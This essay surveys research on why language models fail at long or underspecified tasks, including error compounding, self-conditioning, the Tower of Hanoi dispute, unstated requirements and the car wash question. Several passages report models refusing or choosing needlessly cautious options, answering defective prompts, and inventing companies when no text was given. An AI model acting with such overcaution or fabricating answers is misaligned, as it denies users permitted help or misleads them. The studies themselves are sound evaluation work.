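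Applying this to Apple's puzzles also requires assuming that the models already had the right plan. Sinha and colleagues infer this from the many correct moves the models made before their first wrong one. This inference is reasonable for a puzzle whose solution keeps repeating one pattern, but in other puzzles a model can make a few correct moves without knowing how to finish.

### How accuracy per step limits the length of a task

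Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*. Its chance of getting *H* steps right in a row is *p*ᴴ, by the same arithmetic as for a prompt with many rules. The horizon length is the number of steps at which this chance falls to a chosen level *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ = *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% chance of no errors | Steps at a 90% chance of no errors |
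|---|---|---|
| 95% | 14 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When *p* is close to 1, the horizon at 50% is roughly 0.693/(1 − *p*), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy does this, but it would add less than one point to the score on a test of single steps. Short tests can therefore suggest that progress is slowing while the length of task a model can complete is growing fast, which is the "illusion" in the title of Sinha's paper.

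The formula assumes that the chance of an error stays constant, that one error doesn't affect the next, and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues use these assumptions only for illustration, but some tasks come close to the first two. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) treats one type of carrying error in long additions as equally likely at each opportunity, regardless of earlier errors. This often matches the mistakes models make, particularly those of Gemma 3 27B.

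In other tasks the error rate grows. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) models it as rising linearly with the number of steps, and reports that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. If the rate started at 1% and rose by 0.01 percentage points per step, the horizon would be about 54 steps, compared with 69 at a constant 1%.

Correcting mistakes would lengthen the horizon, but agents seldom do it unprompted. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that when nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistake in only about one run in seven. Repairing one error in seven would lengthen the horizon at 99% accuracy from 69 steps to about 80. The real benefit may be larger, because the researchers analysed failed runs, which excludes those that agents rescued.

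### Keeping a running total

To test execution by itself, Sinha and colleagues gave the model the knowledge and the plan it needed. They put a dictionary in the prompt that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 five-letter words, then supplied the plan as one word per turn. The model had to look up each word's number, add it to the running total and reply with the new total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

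The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had to answer without thinking. All but the two smallest, with 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect on the first word. Yet within 15 turns, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. By the formula, that is an average accuracy of about 95% per step. At that rate, a model adding up six dishes would get the total wrong about one time in four.

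A few of the failures came from breaking the rules on answer format. Qwen3-8B sometimes included its working in the answer, as in "39 + 51 = 90", although the test allowed only the final number. For most models, format errors affected around a tenth of the samples, and Sinha and colleagues don't consider them the main cause of the decline.

The models stayed nearly perfect over many turns when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. When they received each number directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy fell slowly. It fell much faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The hard part seems to be keeping a value up to date while doing something else.

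### Errors that lead to more errors

Accuracy on each turn also declined as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so carried-over errors can't explain the decline. The two remaining possible causes were that the context was getting longer, which also weakens rule-following, and that it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes.

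To separate the effect of length from self-conditioning, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones. In one version of the history every total was correct, and in the others a chosen share was wrong. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which is an effect of length. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong replies rose, and this additional drop is self-conditioning.

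Larger models coped better with length. Non-thinking models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they still got worse as the history contained more errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A larger model is better at picking up patterns from its context, including patterns of mistakes. Gumaan's experiment with failed tool calls showed the opposite trend, but only among very small models.

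Switching on thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, which were then as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern in the text. The software also deleted the thinking from previous turns, and the models did not refer to their earlier answers in their new thinking.

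Simpler remedies helped less. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when prompted to write out their working. Asking models to recheck the total each turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled its context. Deleting all but the latest turns worked well, but only because the running total contains everything the next step needs. This wouldn't work for the caterer's plan, where later steps still need the list of dishes.

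Self-conditioning differs from carrying a wrong value forward. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process hundreds of short records without thinking and number each reply. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the number in one reply by 10. In all 20 runs, the model went on counting from the wrong number, adding one correctly each time. When the correct count appeared before every message, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps. Unlike a repeated rule, this reminder contained the exact value the model needed.

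When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model made mistakes even with the counter in all 20 runs. Its accuracy on the records changed much less, if at all. A value that the model carries from step to step can evidently become wrong while the steps still look fine.

Errors carried over from earlier steps can outnumber new ones. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) describes a run of 64 additions in which 19 results were wrong because the model no longer had a value it needed, and another 26 were wrong because they depended on those results. None of the errors came from a separate mistake in calculation.

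It is less certain how common self-conditioning is in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three tests of agents and judged that something similar had happened in about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld. They point out that deciding which steps were wrong is subjective in such tasks.

### How many steps a model can take in one reply

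The caterer wanted one total for the whole list, which is closer to another of Sinha's tests, in which the model received many words at once and had to give only the final sum. The researchers searched for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without thinking or writing out their working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than about six words. DeepSeek-R1, the thinking version of V3, could handle over 100.

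GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 2,176 words, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were constant and independent, these lengths would imply an accuracy per step of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini. A difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would let GPT-5 handle a list eighteen times as long. A model could in principle add many numbers in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to shortcut. Without written working, no model could multiply even two matrices. As in the first test, thinking helped greatly.

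No one seems to have published a rerun of this test with 2026 models. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) gave a stricter task to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight thinking model from OpenAI. The task was to compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length fingerprint through 64 rounds of mixing. External tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to make 196 tool calls in the right order and carry four large numbers from one call to the next, and a single wrong digit would make the final result wrong.

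On one hosting service, 34 runs produced a fingerprint, and 21 of those runs (62%) were entirely correct. If each call were 99% accurate, 14% of runs would be expected to succeed, so the actual rate implies an accuracy of about 99.75% per call. But another 71 runs never produced a fingerprint, some because the researchers had stopped them during development and others because they looped or ended early. Counting all 105 runs, the success rate was 20%.

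In seven runs, the model also jumped straight from round 39 to round 48, a pattern that independent errors wouldn't produce. When Pai and Xian replaced the tools with a second copy of the model and took a majority vote on each calculation, arithmetic errors rarely caused failures. Most failures came from the first model passing on a wrong number.

The model succeeded only if its thinking from earlier turns stayed in the context. When that thinking was removed or moved into the visible replies, runs usually failed early. This makes it doubtful that deleting old thinking is a general fix for self-conditioning. In the running-total test, the visible answers already contained everything needed for later turns, whereas gpt-oss-120b apparently relied on its earlier thinking.

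### Short problems that length can't explain

Some of the basic reasoning errors people reported involved very few steps. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 short problems, most of which he wrote himself, and reported that it solved none. One was an altered version of the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle.

In the standard version, four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The A and the 7 need checking, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The K and the 4 can't break the rule whatever is on their other sides, although many people choose the 4. The puzzle contains all the necessary information and takes only four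 short checks.

Arkoudas anticipated the objection that people make mistakes too. He replied that a competent person may slip when tired but then corrects the error, whereas someone who keeps making the same basic mistakes under repeated questioning lacks the underlying concepts. He thought GPT-4 lacked them. Sinha draws a similar distinction, arguing that a model that is almost perfect on single steps has the necessary competence. The two papers are compatible because Arkoudas's problems, unlike Sinha's, require the model to work out the steps itself.

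His conclusion that GPT-4 was "utterly incapable of reasoning" goes further than 21 failures can support. He chose the problems himself and analysed the answers in depth instead of measuring success rates. He also acknowledged occasional "flashes of analytical brilliance", which are hard to reconcile with a complete inability. But the failures show that long tasks weren't GPT-4's only weakness. Rerunning the problems on a 2026 model wouldn't be a reliable test, because they have been public since 2023 and may be in its training data.

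There are much better measurements of a simpler error. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters a girl called Alice has, then asked how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has two sisters, the answer is three, because Alice is his sister too. GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. The other conventional models scored below 40%, and many never got it right.

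The numbers in the question should make no difference, but GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair and almost never with another, over 60 attempts at each. The models could do the separate operations. Given the same opening sentence, they could say how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has and how many girls there are in total. The last of these has the same answer as the original question.

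The models seem to have failed to identify which calculation the question required. Length can't be the cause, since the solution is a single addition. Random slips don't fit well either, because the most common answer on the hard versions was wrong, so a majority vote over many attempts wouldn't help. In Sinha's terms, this is closer to a planning error, although the prompt contains every fact needed (assuming that the siblings share both parents).

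Newer models did better, but part of the improvement may come from having seen the question in training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the question was published in May 2024, solved it nearly every time but did badly on a close variant involving both Alice and Bob, which wasn't yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues produced the same pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original question.

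Thinking models did clearly better than conventional models even on the less familiar variants. Averaged over three of these, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%, while the largest conventional models scored below 20%. On a variant about friends, DeepSeek-R1 scored 59%. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output scored only 0.3%, despite getting 94% on a set of competition mathematics problems. None of the models tested is newer than 2025, so these scores don't show how 2026 models perform.

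### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known puzzle in *The Illusion of Thinking* is the Tower of Hanoi. The solver must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was nearly perfect at five disks. Accuracy collapsed starting at about seven or eight disks in the models tested, which also included DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Near that point the models' reasoning started to get shorter, although they were well below their output limit.

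Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution procedure in the prompt, and the models failed at about the same puzzle size as before. This surprised the team, because following a procedure should be much easier than inventing one. But Sinha's argument predicts this result. If the models already knew how to solve the puzzle and went wrong in carrying out the moves, telling them how to solve it wouldn't help. The result was similar for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle whose solution the models were less likely to have memorised, which makes it more likely that the difficulty lay in carrying out the moves.

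*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus, was the most widely discussed reply. It argued that models stopped because the list of moves was getting too long, and quoted output in which one model gave this reason. It also showed that some models could write a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. The trials were few, but the result suggests that the models had learned the method.

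The output limit is a poor explanation for the original failures. By Lawsen's corrected estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, well beyond the point of collapse. Lawsen therefore suggests that models stopped before reaching the limit. But Shojaee's team replied that models typically made an illegal or wrong move first, around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. If the models had only stopped early, the moves they did list would have been correct. In a separate retest, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also concluded that token limits weren't the main factor.

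A constant error rate doesn't fit the results perfectly either, because it would put the first mistake at roughly the same move whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. The randomness with which models normally pick tokens doesn't explain the errors either. When Shojaee's team switched it off, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at eight disks fell from 18% to zero.

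Lawsen's other objection, that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible, was right. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models wrong for failing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that a boat for three can carry at most five pairs across. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases, along with Hanoi puzzles of more than 12 disks.

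Even after the correction, the River Crossing results fit poorly with the argument about execution. Models failed the puzzle even with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong after about four moves, although it could make 31 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, so length is not the obstacle. The prompt gives the rules but not the crossings, so the model has to find the plan itself. Shojaee's team suspects that the models had seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

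Shojaee's and Sinha's teams disagree less about the Tower of Hanoi than their papers' titles suggest, since both think the models fail to carry out steps they have been given. Shojaee's team counts this as a limit on reasoning, while Sinha's treats it as a separate problem. Sinha's reading would be more natural for a person, because someone who explained the method correctly and then misplaced a disk on move 100 would still understand the puzzle. But that person would probably also notice the mistake and go back, which these models rarely managed. An AI Alignment Forum essay, *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, objects that Shojaee's Apple paper passes over mundane explanations in favour of a grand one.

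Later results support the narrower reading. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) numbered the disks in a random order so that memorised solutions wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and the curve matched an error model in which small random errors accumulate. The same error model fitted results on a problem about choosing numbers from a list, for which the prompt spelled out the procedure. A good fit can't rule out other causes, but it shows that accuracy can seem to collapse suddenly without the language model losing the method.

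Newer models' accuracy still collapses when they have to write out every move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and again found that accuracy fell sharply beyond a certain puzzle size. *LEAD* (2026), which also gave models the best strategy in the prompt, concluded that they need to break a long task into parts to carry it out reliably. Using that approach, the system in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. The caterer could use the same idea by asking for a subtotal after each dish, or could let the model run a line of code to add the six numbers.

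## Details the prompt leaves unsaid

An unspecified detail is one that matters to the result but isn't in the prompt. The caterer didn't mention that soup doesn't suit guests who have to stand, assuming that anyone would see why. The leek soup broke no rule and didn't come from a mistake in a step. Every prompt leaves out a great many such details, and missing one doesn't always show a lack of common sense.

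### Facts, conventions and preferences

Some unstated details are facts of the situation that any adult would infer from the prompt. For example, someone eating soup needs a free hand for the spoon and somewhere to put the bowl. Other details are conventions that most readers expect, such as listing a recipe's ingredients before its method. The rest are private preferences. If a caterer's client hates coriander and the prompt doesn't mention it, the model can only ask or guess.

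A model clearly shows a lack of common sense only when it misses a fact about the situation. A model that breaks a convention may be following one from another country or trade. For example, a British cook expects grams, while an American may expect cups. Missing a private preference doesn't show a lack of common sense, although a good assistant would ask about a preference if a wrong guess would cause serious problems.

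Some details fit more than one of these descriptions. Suppose the model had chosen pork for the warm dish. Most adults know that a crowd of 120 probably includes people who don't eat pork, and caterers by convention offer them something else. But the hosts may know all their guests and want pork anyway. The model could reasonably propose it, as long as it mentioned that some guests might not eat it.

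Expertise also makes this division less clear. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, includes a client, Anna, who moved out of her flat in August 2024. She asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. One agent correctly answered that both dates qualify for a large tax exemption, but didn't warn her that she would lose it if the sale slipped past August 2027. Most adults have never heard of this deadline, but a competent tax adviser would mention it.

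When a prompt gives the model a professional's job, it is fair to compare the model with a competent member of that profession. Current models still have trouble meeting that standard. GPT-6.2 Astra got the highest score, 41.4%, in Surge AI's similar test of legal work, where agents have to work out what the client needs. That score depends on legal skill as well as on seeing what the client left unsaid.

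### What models do without being told

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Some came from prompts already in use. GPT-4o suggested others by listing ways replies could fail and by examining the mistakes of smaller models. Three people reviewed the list, and any requirement that at least one of them considered important was kept.

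Each prompt stated ten of a task's 20 requirements, and the selection varied from prompt to prompt. Yang and colleagues could therefore compare how often a model met the same requirement when the prompt stated it and when it didn't. A program or a language model checked the replies, and the language model agreed with human checkers 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The thinking model o3-mini did this in 44.7% of cases, about a fifth more often than Llama 3.3 70B.

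Results varied widely by type of requirement. Models reliably met 70.7% of unstated requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but only 22.9% of those that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather. An opening summary suits almost any reply, so a model can learn to write one by habit, but it has to recognise when a particular trip needs a weather warning. The soup is similar, because guests need one-handed food only at certain events.

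Most of the requirements that Yang and colleagues describe are conventions, and some may be closer to private preferences, since one reviewer's vote was enough. The 41.1% is therefore a poor measure of common sense and a better measure of how far a user can rely on a model's habits.

Those habits were less stable than compliance with stated rules. Changing the rest of the prompt affected compliance with unstated requirements more than twice as much as compliance with stated ones. Yang and colleagues also compared successive versions of GPT-4o and of Llama 3. After an update, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. For example, with the same prompt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim.

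### The trouble with stating everything

Writing every requirement into the prompt can make models follow them less reliably. When Yang and colleagues stated one requirement, models met it 98.7% of the time. When they stated 19 at once, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but compliance with others fell for no obvious reason. GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

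Users who leave requirements out of a prompt rely on the model's default behavior, which can change with the next update. But stating every requirement makes the model less likely to follow each one.

One way to reduce the problem is to state only the requirements the model wouldn't meet anyway. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that tried different selections of requirements on Llama 3.3. It cut prompt length by more than 40% and raised the average score across all requirements, stated or not, by 3.8 points. Most of the gain came from product descriptions, where the score rose by almost 9 points, compared with 2 or less in the other two tasks. The best selection depends on the model, so a developer would have to repeat the search after a model update.

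Kantzer, the chief technology officer of a start-up called Truss, came to a similar view after heavy use of GPT-4. In *Lessons after a half-billion GPT tokens*, he reports that prompts worked better when they didn't spell out common knowledge. To find out which US state a text was about, his team gave the model a list of all 50 states with ID numbers and asked for the matching number. By his estimate this worked more than 98% of the time, which wasn't good enough. But the model consistently put the correct state in a separate name field without being asked, so the team dropped the numbers and used the names.

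Kantzer concludes that over-specifying a prompt confuses GPT-4, but his example doesn't quite show that, because the first prompt also required the model to convert each name into a number. The conversion may have caused the errors, especially since they were most common among the many states beginning with M. Asking for the name while still supplying the list would have distinguished between the two explanations. Kantzer says his team had no time for systematic evaluation.

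The dilemma is probably milder for models that can follow hundreds of rules. Yang's test with 19 requirements used only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, neither of which is a reasoning model. By spring 2026, several models could include all 500 required words in a report, so they should be able to meet 19 ordinary requirements for a product description.

However, required words are among the easiest rules to follow, and the requirements that users most need to state are often conditional. In another Surge AI test, HANDBOOK.md, agents do office work while following long company policies. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 52.3%. The work itself is hard, so some of the failures may have other causes, but the result gives little reason to think a model will apply everything in a long document.

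Better rule-following wouldn't solve the whole problem either. A longer list may hurt the model's performance less than it did in 2024, but the caterer still can't list a requirement she hasn't thought of.

### Answering when the model should ask

Sometimes a prompt lacks something the model can't supply, and the model answers anyway. Because of a software bug, Kantzer's prompts sometimes asked GPT to list the companies mentioned in a text but didn't include the text. The prompts told GPT to return a blank if it found nothing relevant, but it often invented companies, including Sunshine Bakery and Golden Grain Bakery.

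Gupta, in *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models*, tested this behaviour with 400 defective prompts. Each lacked information, had several possible meanings, contradicted itself or made no sense, so the right response was to ask for clarification, refuse or defer. Four models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, gave substantive answers to between 58.0% and 98.8% of the prompts. Adding an instruction about clarification reduced this rate only for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

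Gupta also initially reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to ambiguous prompts with a cascade of refusals. A revised analysis attributed this to the test set-up rather than a stable feature of the model. The model had received the prompts one after another in the same conversation, so earlier refusals may have encouraged later ones. The revision gave each prompt its own session, repeated the test three times and used both a broad and a strict definition of over-compliance. Over-compliance, the main finding, was still widespread.

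How serious this is depends on what is missing. If the caterer doesn't specify a garnish, she would probably rather have the model choose one than stop to ask. If she forgets to give the number of guests, the model has to ask or clearly state its assumption, because every quantity depends on that number. Gupta chose prompts that models should not simply answer, so the rates don't show how often models guess wrongly in ordinary use. But the same tendency did harm in conversations where users gave their requirements one at a time and models answered before receiving them all.

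### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question about a car wash became a popular test of common sense. Someone posting as Kévin on Mastodon asked, "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away ..." According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), he tried it on ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity, and all four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

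*The Car Wash Test* traces the question to a Reddit post that gave the distance to a car wash and asked whether to walk or drive, but never mentioned wanting to wash the car. Someone might go to a car wash because they work there or want to check the prices, so the reader has to guess the purpose of the trip, although it is easy to guess. Kévin's version states the purpose, so the reader only has to infer that the car has to come too.

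In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich asked each model Kévin's question ten times for Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Five models said "drive" every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. GPT-5 said it seven times. Thirty-three models never said it, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to "walk to the car wash, then drive your car through the wash", even though the car would still be at home.

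A right answer didn't always show that the model had understood the problem. In a preliminary run, Perplexity's Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but recommended walking. Oddly, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small older model, got a perfect score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got only four out of ten.

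Wunderlich also had a polling company put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said "drive". The poll is weak evidence against the claim that "any adult would infer" the unstated fact, because respondents had only two buttons to choose from and no reason to care about the answer. Very few people would actually walk to get their car washed, so a fairer comparison is with someone who has a dirty car and wants it clean.

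In a later poll of 35 models on the same question, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car* recorded 22 answers for walking and 12 for driving. GPT-5.4 Mini recommended walking because starting the car, manoeuvring and parking would take longer.

### SimpleBench catches up with its human baseline

A single famous question is a poor guide to progress, partly because newer models may have seen it in training. SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, along with trick questions. The questions require no special knowledge, and most are not public. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, models answer each question five times, and the score is their average accuracy.

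Nine people averaged 83.7% on SimpleBench. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% in 2024, and Gemini 3 Pro led the models in November 2025 with 76.4%. By September 2026, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%. The introduction on the test's home page, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, still ranks people above every model, but its top score is an earlier 81.9% for Claude Fable.

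The best models are now level with the human baseline, but the test can't show that they are better. The nine people answered only 25 questions each, so chance could move their average by about five points either way. The standard prompt also tells models to "always pick the most realistic answer", which warns them to think about how the situation would work in practice. The caterer's prompt contains no such warning.

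Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues found in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) that the best models still aren't fully consistent on elementary questions. The top five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer all four questions in a related family correctly. However, most of the remaining mistakes involved reading images, as did 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models tested.

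### Missing common sense or answering the usual question

According to IBM's *The viral "car wash" LLM challenge doesn't mean what you think*, sceptics took the answers to the car wash question as proof that AI isn't very intelligent. Others connected the answers to the frame problem, a long-standing puzzle about how an AI system can tell which of countless unstated facts matter.

Another explanation is that models have learned to take questions at face value. When people give a short distance and ask whether to walk or drive, they nearly always want to know if the trip is worth driving. The question also suggests that walking is possible, because nobody would normally ask when the car has to go too. One user reported that GPT-5.2 answered "walk" to the original question but "drive" once the prompt added that the car was at home.

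Asking the model about the fact directly can help distinguish between these explanations. The model should fail if it lacks the relevant knowledge, but answer correctly if its original error came from answering the question it expected rather than the one it was asked.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,145 requests that sound ordinary but can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling an electric car at a petrol station. The requests also contain numbers that invite a calculation. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, pointed out the problem and declined to go along with the plan in 54.8% of cases, and GPT-5.5 did so in 45.5%. These figures don't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because the researchers selected requests that made a strong model fail.

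Models often mentioned the problem and then helped with the impossible plan anyway. Wu and colleagues went back to these cases with four models and asked about the underlying fact without the original task. The models answered correctly in more than 90% of the cases. The researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but the way the task is presented suppresses it.

That is convincing for the cases they retested, but the model had already mentioned the problem in all of them. In another 29% to 60% of replies, depending on the model, it carried out the request without objecting. Wu and colleagues didn't retest those replies, so some could still reflect missing knowledge.

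Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, looked more closely at how the unstated requirement affects the answer. They gave seven open-weight models the car wash question with distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and compared it with a trip to a coffee shop. Without letting the models think first, they measured the preference for walking at distance *d* as

*s*(*d*) = ln *p*(walk) − ln *p*(drive)

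A positive score favours walking. If a model treated the need to bring the car as decisive, its score for the car wash would be negative at every distance. Instead, the scores for both trips fell in much the same way as the distance grew:

*s*(car wash) ≈ *s*(coffee shop) + δ

Here δ is a roughly constant shift towards driving, which ranged from −2.0 in one model to −10.1 in another. The goal of washing the car therefore affected the answer, but so did the distance, which should have been irrelevant. Six of the seven models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Asked only about a car wash 5 kilometres away, those six would have recommended driving and seemed to understand the problem.

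The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance. Even for a coffee shop 10 metres away, it only slightly favoured walking, so a small shift was enough to change its answer. In Wunderlich's test, where models gave their reasoning, the same model answered "drive" only once in ten tries.

Li and colleagues then wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes the hidden requirement. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. A model that always chooses the more cautious option would get the couch right and the lamp wrong. The researchers scored ten models by selectivity, which is the rate at which a model chooses the cautious option when the situation requires it minus the rate when it does not.

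Human raters scored 0.867, and only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored higher, at 0.876. The human score is somewhat inflated because Li and colleagues kept only pairs on which the raters largely agreed. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time the requirement applied, but it also chose the cautious option in 18% of trials where nothing required it. The ten models made this second kind of error in 12% to 39% of such trials, compared with about 10% for people.

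The models also did worse on questions where an object has to be at the destination. They got 73% of these right when the requirement applied, compared with at least 92% for other hidden requirements. They chose driving only 46% of the time on average when asked about going across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car. Neither Li's nor Wu's test includes GPT-6 or Claude Fable, so the newest models may do better.

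Neither side of the dispute explains all of this. Models without common sense would not handle most hidden requirements so well, and models that took questions at face value would not apply requirements that aren't there. Li's results fit better with models that weigh an unstated fact against other cues in the prompt, even when that fact should decide the answer. In practice, this can still amount to a lack of common sense, because the advice is just as useless whether the model didn't know the fact or gave it too little weight.

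The soup is harder to excuse than a wrong answer about the car wash, because a request for a warm dish at a standing reception isn't a trick question. But a long prompt may make such a mistake more likely. In Wu's test, models missed more problems when the request contained more irrelevant numbers, and the caterer's prompt is full of quantities. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended driving in all 100 trials with a short prompt that set out a method of reasoning. When the same text was part of a longer prompt from a working product, the model recommended driving in at most 30% of trials. This result covers only one model and one question, but it suggests that a model that solves a short puzzle may still fail on a two-page brief.

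The caterer could add a general instruction to check for hidden problems. Wu and colleagues found that such instructions helped the two models they tested considerably. But every request in their test was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored perfectly. When Li and colleagues tried three general instructions on four models, only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. An instruction to list the necessary conditions made GPT-5.4 over-cautious more often without making it noticeably better at spotting real problems. With a similar instruction, the caterer's model might reject the chicken skewers along with the soup.

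A more concrete request may work better. The caterer could ask the model to start each dish with a sentence on how a guest holding a glass will eat it. She wouldn't have to foresee that the model might suggest soup, and the model would have to describe how the guest manages the bowl before writing the recipe.

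## Do larger and newer models make fewer of these errors?

Developers have replaced many of the models tested so far, and anyone who complains about a model is likely to hear that the next one will do better. That prediction depends on scale improving models, and "scale" can mean three different things.

### Three kinds of scale

A new generation of models usually combines three changes: more parameters and pre-training text, longer training afterwards on following instructions and on tasks that reward good results, and more time to think before each answer. If GPT-5 follows more rules than GPT-4o did, the comparison doesn't show which change was responsible.

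Other comparisons come closer to isolating one change. Comparing models of different sizes from one family, such as Qwen3, roughly shows the effect of size, because their developer trains them in similar ways. Comparing a raw model with its chat version shows the effect of later training. Some models let users turn thinking on or off, so researchers can test the same parameters with and without it.

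The argument that the failures will shrink has three premises: error rates fall with scale, they fall for following rules and carrying out simple steps as well as for recalling facts, and they fall faster than users lengthen their tasks.

### A bet about silly mistakes

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had failed. In one, someone puts two trophies on a table and adds another, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. In *My Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried nine of these prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022. He counted five to seven correct answers, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, including one about getting a wide table through a doorway, and scored the newer version 4.5 out of six.

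Alexander argued that the examples were poor evidence for Marcus's view that such models lack real intelligence, because a bigger model usually solved them within a year or two. He didn't claim to have refuted the view itself.

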